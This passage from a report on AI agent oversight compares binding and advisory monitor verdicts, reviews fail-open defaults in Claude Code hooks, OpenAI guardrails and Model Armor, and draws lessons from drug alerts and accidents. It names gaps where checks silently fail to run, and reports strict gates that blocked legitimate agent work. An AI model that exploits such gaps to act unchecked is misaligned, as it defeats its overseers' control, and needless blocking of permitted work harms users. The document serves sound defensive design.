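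Reddy and colleagues put four small programs in front of the agent's tools. Each reads the booking and checks one policy rule before a change goes through. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent in 250 runs. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so one forbidden cancellation fails the run, while blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover.

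The four programs behind the average performed very differently. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42. When they tested a set of five checks and removed one at a time, removing the cancellation check lowered success, while removing any one of the other four raised it.

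Recovery also depends on the agent. On one task, the agent repeatedly met the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent overall but did worse on three tasks in which a check had blocked it. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. In the benchmark's shop tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, the gates brought no benefit. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The drop may be due to chance, but a bug in one check did block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

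This study did not test giving the agent the same message as advice that it could ignore. Each refusal came with a reason, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reason may account for part of the recovery. The experiment shows that gates can raise success, but not how much of the gain a warning alone would have achieved.

### What a strict gate stops

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) test the effect of refusing a call separately from the effect of explaining the refusal. Their gate checks each proposed call against a policy written for the proof checker Lean. They ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench in three conditions: no gate, a gate that reports only that the call did not run, and a gate that also names the broken rule and gives a hint.

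The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data in 28 of 1,390 runs without the gate, and none in the runs with it. The zero is partly true by definition, since the gate's own policy determines which calls count as forbidden, but it confirms that the blocks took effect. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy flagged 5.6 percent of those with the plain gate and 9.7 percent of those without a gate, though some of the flags were mistakes.

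The number of calls a gate blocks is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Across the two guarded conditions, the gate stopped 1,702 calls, far more than the 33 that did damage without it. Many repeated a call the gate had already refused. Another 551 were invalid, mostly attempts to use tools that belong to the customer, and would probably have failed anyway. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy caused 164 of the blocks, and faults in the gate's adapter caused 72.

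Task success fell from 72.7 percent without the gate to 68.9 percent with the plain refusal. With the explanation it was 70.9 percent, and the difference from the ungated figure may be due to chance. The explanation also made agents less likely to repeat refused calls and more likely to meet the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Agents recovered 9.1 percent of denied actions with the explanation and 5.5 percent with the plain refusal. Both rates are low, though many of the denied actions had no permitted version.

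Another option is to replace the forbidden action with a compliant one. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, Agent-C, that does this, and the substitution raised task success in its evaluation. Sankar and colleagues searched for replacements after the runs had ended, and could prove one acceptable for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call. The agents never received these replacements, so the effect on task success is unknown.

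A second benchmark, DTap, mixes legitimate tasks with instructions designed to make the agent do harm. Sankar and colleagues used it to test a very strict policy that let agents read customers' records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but that of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, their success rate stayed at about 75 percent while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. In the other domains, a measure of detection accuracy would not reveal the lost work, because the gate made few mistakes in applying its rules and the rules themselves prohibited the changes that legitimate tasks required.

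### Drug alerts that doctors can and cannot dismiss

Hospitals have used advisory verdicts for much longer. When a clinician orders two drugs that interact dangerously, the ordering software shows a warning, which the clinician can usually dismiss. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90 percent.

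Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right response, so such figures don't necessarily show alert fatigue, though people often attribute them to it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many or because most are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers sampled from frequently overridden types. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 earlier reviews had defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, because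 badly designed alerts can also cause a high override rate.

Advisory alerts still do some good. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from a US government health agency, finds moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with decision support reduce medication errors.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial in which they and their colleagues tested something close to a binding block. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. They assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Pennsylvania hospitals to two groups. In one, the software refused orders for the second drug. Clinicians could override the refusal by phoning the pharmacy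 or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already standard practice.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened in 57 percent of the 194 alerts in the blocking group and 13.5 percent of the 148 comparable cases in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

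The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the blocking group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the comparison group was ethical.

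The trial is good evidence that a block changes behaviour more than a phone call does. However, the warning's wording, timing and source also differed between the groups, so the trial does not isolate the effect of enforcement. It also did not settle whether the block was good for patients. The researchers counted the delays but not the bleeding that the block may have prevented, so Strom and Schinnar could not say which was greater.

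### When a binding verdict is worth its cost

Where a monitor had good evidence, enforcing its verdict worked better than showing it to the agent, and the result depended less on which model was acting. How much harm enforcement does depends on the number of false alarms, and therefore on how rare real violations are. In Dip and colleagues' benchmark, six of every seven runs contained a fault. The judge with evidence flagged 82.4 percent of faulted runs and 13.9 percent of clean ones, so about 97 percent of its flags were right and ignoring them was usually a mistake.

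If only 1 run in 100 had a fault, the same judge would raise about 82 correct flags and 1,376 false ones in 10,000 runs. An agent that ignored every flag would be right to do so about 94 percent of the time.

The table allows a rough estimate of when this judge's blocks do more harm than good. Compared with no monitor, they removed 67.9 wrong answers per 100 faulted runs, and cost 12.9 correct answers per 100 faulted runs and 3.2 per 100 clean runs. If *f* is the share of runs with a fault, the two sides balance when

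67.9*f* = 12.9*f* + 3.2(1 − *f*),

which gives *f* ≈ 5.5 percent. Below that, the blocks cost more right answers than they prevent wrong ones. The figure is only illustrative, because the loss of 3.2 points is small compared with the variation between models. SilentGuard lost no accuracy on clean runs, so it prevented about five wrong answers for every right one it lost, however rare the faults. If violations are rare, then, a developer gains more by enforcing a few exact checks than by enforcing a fallible judge on everything. The calculation also weighs a missing answer as heavily as a wrong one. That is too harsh on blocking if a wrong answer triggers an irreversible payment, and too lenient if the patient needs the antibiotic today.

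The choice of tasks also changes the measured benefit. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 12.4 points across all 50 airline tasks, but by 30.0 points on eight tasks selected because they contained the relevant failure. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one action, the gain was 19.2 points. If gates blocked actions in only 2 percent of an airline's real customer tasks, the same 19.2-point gain on those tasks would raise overall success by less than half a point.

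The hospital figures transfer even less directly. They come from one pair of drugs and from people who knew their patients and could phone a pharmacist. A software agent can retry within seconds and can't consult a person unless the developer provides one. The 57 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would abandon a blocked payment, just as the 74.0 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent at work reports a wrong number.

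## What deployed systems do when the monitor fails

Developers who make a monitor's verdict binding must also decide what happens when the monitor crashes, hangs or can't be reached. If they don't, the software's default applies. Defaults differ between makers, and sometimes between two features of the same product.

The table compares the documentation of four makers. Anthropic's Claude Code can run a developer's own checks, called hooks, and so can its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same software. OpenAI offers guardrails in its Agents SDK and in a separate library described in OpenAI's *Quickstart*. Google's Model Armor service screens the text going into and out of a model. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers its use on Google's own platform, and LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how to call it from LiteLLM,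 a gateway that passes an application's requests on to models from many companies.

| Maker and check | When it runs | What blocks | On error | On timeout | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code command or HTTP hook | Before the tool call | Exit code 2 (command hooks) or a structured "deny" | Call continues to the normal permission checks | Same as on error | Block on failure; length of timeout |
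| Anthropic: Agent SDK callback | Before the tool call | A returned "deny" | Call continues to the normal permission checks | Call blocked | Block on failure; length of timeout |
| OpenAI: Agents SDK input guardrail | Alongside the agent | A "tripwire", which ends the run | Not specified | Not specified | Run before the agent instead |
| OpenAI: Agents SDK tool guardrail | Before or after the tool | Rejected content, or a tripwire | Not specified | Not specified | Position; reject or end the run |
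| OpenAI: Guardrails library | Before, during or after the model call | A tripwire | Continues | Not specified separately | Raise an error instead |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor on Google's platform | On prompts and responses | A match, in "inspect and block" mode | Continues unscreened | Continues if the service is unreachable | Inspect only, or also block |
| LiteLLM: Model Armor through the gateway | Before, during or after the model or tool call | A match, except in logging-only mode | Request fails | Not specified separately | Continue on error |

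### Exit codes in Claude Code

A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at a set point in its work. For a hook that runs before a tool call, Claude Code sends a description of the proposed call and waits. When the hook finishes, Claude Code reads its exit code, a number that every program returns to report success or failure. Anthropic gives the codes three meanings:

- 0 means that the hook ran normally. The call goes ahead unless the hook also printed a structured decision against it.
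- 2 means "block". Claude Code stops the call, even if the hook also printed a decision to allow it, and passes the hook's error message to the model as the reason.
- Any other code means that the hook itself failed. The call goes ahead, and the user sees an error notice.

The most common problem is exit code 1, which doesn't block the action even though it is the conventional Unix code for failure and the one a Python script returns when it crashes. Suppose a hook for the payments assistant looks up the day's total before each transfer. If the database is down and the script crashes, the hook returns 1 and the transfer goes ahead. The transfer also goes ahead if someone mistypes the script's path and the script never runs. Anthropic therefore tells developers to use code 2 to enforce a policy and to watch for the error notice the first time a policy hook runs.

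This default probably exists because hooks do many jobs besides enforcement. Anthropic's examples include checking code style, uploading usage figures and showing desktop notifications. A broken notification script shouldn't stop an agent from editing files, but Claude Code can't distinguish one from a broken spending limit, so it handles both failures the same way unless the developer specifies otherwise.

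Most hooks time out after 600 seconds by default. Claude Code then cancels the hook, discards anything it printed, and lets the call continue. A hook that hangs therefore delays the agent by ten minutes and still lets it act without a verdict.

"Continue" here means the call moves on to Claude Code's normal permission checks. The user, the auto mode classifier, or a rule that forbids the command can still stop it. A failed hook is therefore serious mainly when it was the only check, for example because the user had already approved all commands of that kind. Anthropic recommends permission rules for absolute prohibitions, because the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook is only approximate.

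Some actions don't trigger the hook meant to check them. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook that checks file reads doesn't run. On Windows, Claude Code may send shell commands through a separate PowerShell tool, and a hook registered only for the Bash tool doesn't run for those commands.

### The later option to block on failure

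Claude Code gained an `onFailure` setting on 8 October 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). If the developer sets it to "block", a failed hook has the same effect as exit code 2. Failures include a script that can't start, any exit code other than 0 or 2, a timeout, a failed web request and malformed structured output. The old behaviour remains the default.

The setting doesn't stop the action if a hook finishes normally without a usable verdict. For example, a script might print "Do not pay this supplier" and exit with code 0. Anthropic doesn't count plain text as a failure, so there is neither an error nor a structured refusal to stop the payment. A refusal can also come too late. If a hook starts a background process to make the decision and then exits, Claude Code soon stops reading, and a "deny" printed after that has no effect.

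Developers who use the Agent SDK write the check as a callback, a function inside their own application. By default, the tool call continues if the callback crashes but is blocked if the callback exceeds its time limit. Anthropic has a similar timeout rule for checks on user prompts, because a callback may be "a policy gate that must not fail open". That reason applies equally to a crash, and since 3 November 2026 developers have been able to have the call blocked in that case too. The SDK won't start if it can't apply this setting, so an outdated installation can't silently run without it.

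Catching errors inside the function, an ordinary programming habit, defeats this protection. Anthropic advises developers to do this in callbacks that only send notifications, so that a failed message doesn't disturb the agent. But if a guard catches its own error and returns an empty answer, the SDK treats that answer as no objection. The SDK can detect the failure only if the guard passes the error on.

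Whether a failed hook blocks the call can also depend on the computer's other software. On Windows, a failing command hook with no `onFailure` setting can block the call if Git Bash, a common command-line program, is missing. Anthropic warns that a guard written in PowerShell loses this protection once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. A hook that fails closed when a developer tests it on a new laptop might therefore fail open after Git is installed.

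Several other changes in autumn 2026 made Claude Code refuse actions more often when a monitor fails. Since 14 October, if a plugin's hook could block an action but can't receive it or return an answer, Claude Code has refused the action. Since 6 November, when Anthropic's server can't check a call, auto mode in some configurations has asked the user or denied the call instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. Anthropic also fixed a different kind of fault in hooks where a model judges the action according to written instructions. Before the fix, instructions beginning "Block commands that…" could lead Claude Code to allow those commands. A monitor with this fault returns a verdict every time, so neither `onFailure` nor a count of missing verdicts would reveal it.

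### Parallel checks and uncovered calls in OpenAI's SDK

OpenAI's input guardrails still ran in parallel by default when Arcjet, which has a competing product, reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026. The example of a blocking check in OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, has to turn off parallel running explicitly.

In OpenAI's example, the guardrail runs a second agent to classify the user's request, so it needs a complete reply from a model before it can return a verdict. The main agent also needs only one reply before it can propose its first tool call. If the main agent's reply comes first, the SDK may start the tool before the guardrail returns a verdict.

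Whether a guardrail runs also depends on its agent's position in the chain. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a reception agent passes a customer to a payments agent, an input guardrail attached to the payments agent will not run, although a developer reading its configuration might assume that it does. OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that produces the outside effect.

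Tool guardrails do this, but they don't cover the hosted and built-in tools mentioned earlier, or handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. OpenAI explains that the SDK presents handoffs to the model as tools but carries them out by a separate route. A developer can also wrap an agent as a tool for another agent to call, but the function for doing so has no setting for tool guardrails, so the developer has to attach them to the function tools inside the wrapped agent.

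Developers can also mark a tool as needing approval, which pauses the run until a person or a policy program decides. These pauses can fail in the ways Khan measured. For security testing with the owner's permission, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. They have to build this themselves, because applications made with the SDK don't inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

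The advice contrasts with the default in OpenAI's separate library, which continues after an error. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example. A typo in the configuration could therefore disable a check on every request while the application kept working as usual.

### Model Armor's two defaults

On Google's platform, Model Armor should screen each prompt before it reaches the model and each response before the application receives it. An agent's response can contain a proposed tool call, so an unscreened response can lead to an unscreened action. Google Cloud lists three conditions under which the platform skips the screening and continues with the request:

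- Model Armor isn't available in a region where the platform operates.
- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
- An error occurs within Model Armor.

Google says it aims for high availability during connection failures, and its documentation gives no setting that would make the platform refuse the request in these cases. The mode that blocks violations doesn't help, because it governs only what happens after a verdict. The platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota. The request also fails if a region lacks the template, the file that holds the screening rules, but it continues if the whole service is missing there.

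Model Armor may block nothing even when it is working. When a developer turns it on for a whole project with Google's standard command, it starts in "inspect only" mode, which records violations but lets them through. The developer also has to enable logging to view the results. Starting in this mode is a reasonable way to measure false alarms before they can disrupt anyone's work. But a developer may forget to run the second command, which turns blocking on, and wrongly believe that Model Armor is blocking violations.

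LiteLLM does the opposite by default for the same Google service. Its `fail_on_error` setting is initially true, so a request fails if Model Armor has an error. The request also fails if it includes an attachment that LiteLLM can't submit for screening, such as a document over Model Armor's 4-megabyte limit. If the developer changes the setting to false, these attachments pass through unscanned.

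A strict default can give developers a reason to weaken it. Many applications send a link to a stored file instead of the file itself, which LiteLLM says Google's platform recommends. By default, LiteLLM blocks every such request because it never receives the file's contents. A developer could restore service by setting `fail_on_error` to false, but the application would then also send unscreened requests whenever Model Armor was down. LiteLLM therefore offers a narrower setting that lets through only attachments with no contents to scan and still blocks requests on real errors.

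The strict default applies only when the check runs. Unless the developer turns on `default_on`, LiteLLM uses Model Armor only for requests that name it or whose access key or team has it attached. Other requests go through unscreened, and `fail_on_error` doesn't stop them because no error occurs.

LiteLLM takes the same approach with at least one other monitor. *Vigil Guard* describes a check that fails closed by default and has an optional fail-open mode. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a check that runs in parallel with the model while the gateway holds the model's response until the check finishes. The check can still block the response because it has no outside effect until the gateway releases it.

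No maker publishes how many customers use each setting or how many developers have changed the default. Google warns that its integration can "occasionally" expose unscreened text but gives no rate. The default hardly matters if nearly everyone who writes a policy hook now sets `onFailure` to "block", but it determines what happens in most outages if few people know that the setting exists. Only usage data from the makers, or a survey of real configurations, could settle this. The documentation also describes intended behaviour, and the software can behave differently, as the fault in Claude Code's written instructions shows.

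### The case for each default

The argument for failing open is that most actions are harmless. If a monitor goes down for an hour, a fail-open agent keeps doing useful work, and only the few violations in that hour get through. For checks on tone, formatting or code style, the harm from those violations is small and usually reversible. Under a fail-closed policy, an outage in a monitor shared by hundreds of agents stops all of them.

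Penserai's *LLM guardrails*, the documentation of a small open-source project, argues for failing closed because people who turn on a safety check expect an action to stop if the check didn't run. Failing open lets the action go ahead without their having chosen that. Penserai's software also counts the monitor's errors under either policy, so an operator who chooses to fail open can find out how often the monitor fails.

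A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the share of violations among the actions that get no verdict, *H* the loss when a violation takes effect, and *D* the loss from holding up a harmless action. If blocks work, failing closed is cheaper when

*p·H* > (1 − *p*)·*D*.

Suppose each forbidden transfer loses 300 dollars. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 100 violations, the monitor returned no verdict on 50 actions. If those 50 were a random sample, *p* is 1 percent, and failing closed saves money only if holding up a legitimate payment costs less than about 3 dollars. If 20 of the 50 were violations, *p* is 40 percent, and failing closed saves money as long as that cost is below 200 dollars. The operator therefore needs to know whether the monitor tends to fail on suspicious actions.

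The value of *H* depends on how someone uses a check, which the software often can't determine. Claude Code has a hook that can rewrite the agent's messages before they appear on screen. If the hook fails, the user sees the original text. This is harmless when the hook is used to remove formatting marks, as Anthropic suggests. But Anthropic also suggests using it to hide passwords for software services, and in that case a failure displays the password.

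Failing closed is more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If each check has an independent 0.5 percent chance of returning no verdict, an agent that gives up at the first missing verdict would abandon about 22 percent of tasks with 50 checked actions. Asking the monitor once more before blocking would reduce this to about 0.1 percent if the failures really are independent, but a retry does little in an outage that lasts an hour.

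People respond to repeated stoppages by removing the check. The hospital trial that its ethics board stopped early is an extreme case. Claude Code users can't disable a single hook while keeping it in the configuration, so someone annoyed by a failing hook must delete it or switch off all hooks. Administrators can prevent this for hooks they manage centrally. Disabling a check can easily do more damage than failing open. A fail-open monitor with 99.5 percent availability misses 0.5 percent of actions, while a fail-closed monitor that people switch off for one working day in a hundred misses about 1 percent.

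The message a model receives when a call is blocked affects how much of its other work stops. In older versions of Claude Code, when an Agent SDK callback timed out, the model received a message that the user had rejected the call. Agents running unattended then stopped and waited for a person who wasn't there. In the current version, the message is that the hook didn't respond in time. The call is still blocked, but Anthropic reports that the agent now continues its turn, so it can do other work.

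### When stopping halfway does harm

If the monitor fails while the payments assistant is reading an invoice or drafting an email, the assistant can continue, because a later check can still stop the payment or the email. If the monitor fails just before the 300-dollar transfer that would exceed the cap, the transfer should wait, because a one-hour delay seldom harms a legitimate supplier and the office may never recover money sent by mistake.

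Suppose an AI assistant is paying wages to 20 employees, and the monitor fails after the twelfth payment. If the system fails closed and blocks the rest, eight people go unpaid. If it fails open, they get paid, but any wrong amount or account among the remaining eight payments also goes through. A better design has the monitor review the whole list before the first payment, so that an outage can delay the batch but not split it. The approval then has to cover those exact payments, and the system still has to check before each one that the approval hasn't been withdrawn.

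Blocking can also prevent a repair. Suppose the assistant has just paid the wrong account, and the bank accepts recalls for 30 minutes. The recall is a tool call, so a system that fails closed blocks it while the monitor is down, and the loss may become permanent. Cancelling a standing order or locking a stolen card would be blocked too. A developer can let such actions proceed without a verdict, but the exception has to be narrow. A tool that can only cancel a pending payment is safe to exempt, but a refund tool that accepts any recipient can be used to send money to anyone, so it should still require a verdict.

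The right failure policy therefore depends on the action, and a single setting for the whole agent will be wrong for some actions. Claude Code in principle allows separate policies, because developers set `onFailure` on each hook and can give the transfer tool its own hook. Google's integration screens text but doesn't let developers choose what happens during an outage, so an application that makes payments would need another check at the payment tool.

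Delaying the choice between the two policies also helps. The software can hold the payment in a queue, retry the monitor, and ask a person if the outage continues. This requires a deadline and someone available to respond. For unattended work, Claude Code gained a setting in November 2026 that denies any call that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, so the rest of the task can continue. The wages would still be late, but the agent could report this immediately, while someone might still be able to pay them by hand.

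### Web certificates and fail-open checks

Web browsers have a much longer record of fail-open checking. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For many years, browsers asked the authority's server whether a certificate had been revoked. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate, a policy known as soft-fail.

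Browser makers had good reasons to accept certificates when a check got no answer. The certificate authorities' servers sometimes went down, and refusing every certificate without an answer would have made thousands of working websites unreachable. Hotel and airport networks also often block all outside traffic until the user signs in, and the sign-in page may itself need a certificate check.

Adam Langley, a Google engineer working on Chrome, criticised soft-fail in a 2012 blog post. An attacker who can impersonate a website usually controls part of the network between the user and the site, and can therefore normally block the browser's request to the certificate authority. The browser then accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that breaks in a crash, because it works nearly all the time but only when nobody needs it. The checks also slowed page loading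 and revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited. Chrome stopped making most of them and began receiving a short list of important revocations through its updates.

Browser makers never made the strict version of the online check universal. By 2025, they and the certificate authorities were replacing it with methods that don't need an answer at the moment of use. In April 2025, the desktop version of Firefox began checking certificates against a compressed record of revocations that it downloads in advance. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its servers for answering online checks in August 2025 and now publishes lists of revocations instead. The industry's rules also cut the maximum life of certificates from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will reduce it to 47 days by 2029. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last about six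 days generally available, which limits how long a thief can use one even if every revocation check fails.

Certificate expiry is a fail-closed rule with a grace period. An hour-long outage of the renewal service has no effect, because sites renew their certificates well before the deadline. If the outage lasts long enough, the certificates lapse without anyone having to send a message.

Two of the payments assistant's rules could work this way. The software beside the payment tool can track the day's total itself, so it can enforce the cap without contacting a remote monitor. Access can depend on a permission that expires every 15 minutes unless the system renews it. The assistant can then keep working through a short outage, and if the notice that the user has revoked access is lost, it can send things for at most another 15 minutes.

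The rule about personal data doesn't fit this model because each email needs its own verdict, which the monitor can't give until the agent has written it. A browser, by contrast, can download the list of revoked certificates in advance because their status is already known and is the same for everyone. The comparison also overstates the danger of some outages. Langley was describing an attacker who deliberately causes the failure, but a monitor may crash for reasons unrelated to the action it is checking.

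## Accidents and incidents in which an alarm stopped nothing

Accident investigators reconstruct what machines and people actually did, sometimes to a fraction of a second, while documentation describes how software should behave when a check fails. Engineers in transport and heavy industry have long connected detectors to actuators, such as brakes and valves. This connection does the same job as the path from a monitor's verdict to the orchestrator. It failed in all four accidents below, usually in more than one place.

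### Tempe, 2018: a collision recognised too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

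| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path stays clear of the car |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still clear of the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
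| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to avoid her, but for more than four seconds it did not predict a collision. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

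When the system did recognise the emergency, it withheld braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if hard braking could have softened the impact.

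One can estimate from the recorded speeds how much this design mattered. The car had about 22 metres left when the system recognised the emergency. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs

*v*²/2*a* = 19.3²/14 ≈ 27 metres

to stop, so a collision was unavoidable within the software's limit. The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under both limits, braking without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph. Under the looser build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the figure would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that withholding the brakes made the crash worse, but that the late recognition mattered more. Uber's own simulation supports this. With its later software,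 the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking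 command would take priority.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It rarely checked the videos that could have shown operators using their phones.

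Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the worry about false alarms was mistaken at 45 mph.

### Buncefield, 2005: a test that could disable the switch

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, with petrol. The official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, by the two bodies that jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales. Its timeline is short:

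- 18:50: the delivery into the tank begins.
- 03:05: the tank's gauge sticks. The control room screen keeps showing the same level while the petrol rises.
- 05:37: petrol starts to spill from the top of the tank.
- 06:01: someone presses the fire alarm button, and a cloud of petrol vapour explodes almost immediately.

By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

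None of the three alarms that depended on the gauge sounded, because the stuck reading stayed below their thresholds. Staff normally relied on these alarms to tell them when a tank was getting full, so they took the silence to mean there was still room. The gauge was in effect a monitor that had stopped returning a usable verdict, and the depot's practice was to treat that as permission to continue.

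A separate overfill switch should have worked whatever the gauge showed. If the tank's floating lid reached the switch, the switch would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch had a test lever. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal, and raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering the lever was useful only in tanks where the same model of switch detected a low fuel level. In Tank 912, a lowered lever disabled the switch.

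The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but didn't explain this clearly. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After a periodic test, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it, so completing a test could leave the switch useless. A log of successful tests would not have shown this. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

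The control room screen also displayed a red "stop" button that was meant to close the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the maintenance contractor never tested it. A working button might not have prevented the explosion, because a supervisor would first have had to realise that the tank was too full. But it was the only control that could have shut off this pipeline from the supervisors' own site. Without it, they had to phone another terminal or use an alarm point on the neighbouring site.

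Another alarm could have detected that the level had stopped rising during a delivery, but two sources indicate that no such alarm was working that night. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports that the gauge system could compare the expected movement of fuel with the measured level, but that apparently nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only in later versions of the system.

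Management had plenty of warning that the gauge was unreliable, because it had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, and the contractor never properly identified the cause.

One automatic response did work. The fire alarm button also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour and set off the explosion. An automatic response can therefore do harm if its designers haven't considered the conditions in which it will start.

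### Deepwater Horizon, 2010: gas alarms without an engine shutdown

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 40 miles off Louisiana, lost control of the well. Drilling mud and gas burst onto the rig at about 21:50. Gas alarms went off, and then there was an explosion. More gas alarms followed, and then a second explosion, in or next to an engine room, cut off the main electrical power. Eleven people died, and the rig sank two days later.

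The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had 27 combustible gas detectors, according to the National Academies. Each had its own alarm, and 13 also triggered automatic responses such as shutting off ventilation fans. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that detectors at the air inlets and other critical places set off alarms on the bridge, but did not shut down the engines or stop outside air from entering the engine rooms. The bridge crew had to do this by hand but had no training or procedures on when to do it, and nobody shut down the engines after several alarms reached the bridge.

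The Coast Guard concluded only that shutting down the engines immediately might have avoided or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The first explosion was on the drill floor, where an engine shutdown might have made no difference. An automatic shutdown triggered by a false gas alarm could also have caused an accident, because the rig used engine power to hold its position above the well. A loss of power in 2008 had already put that position at risk.

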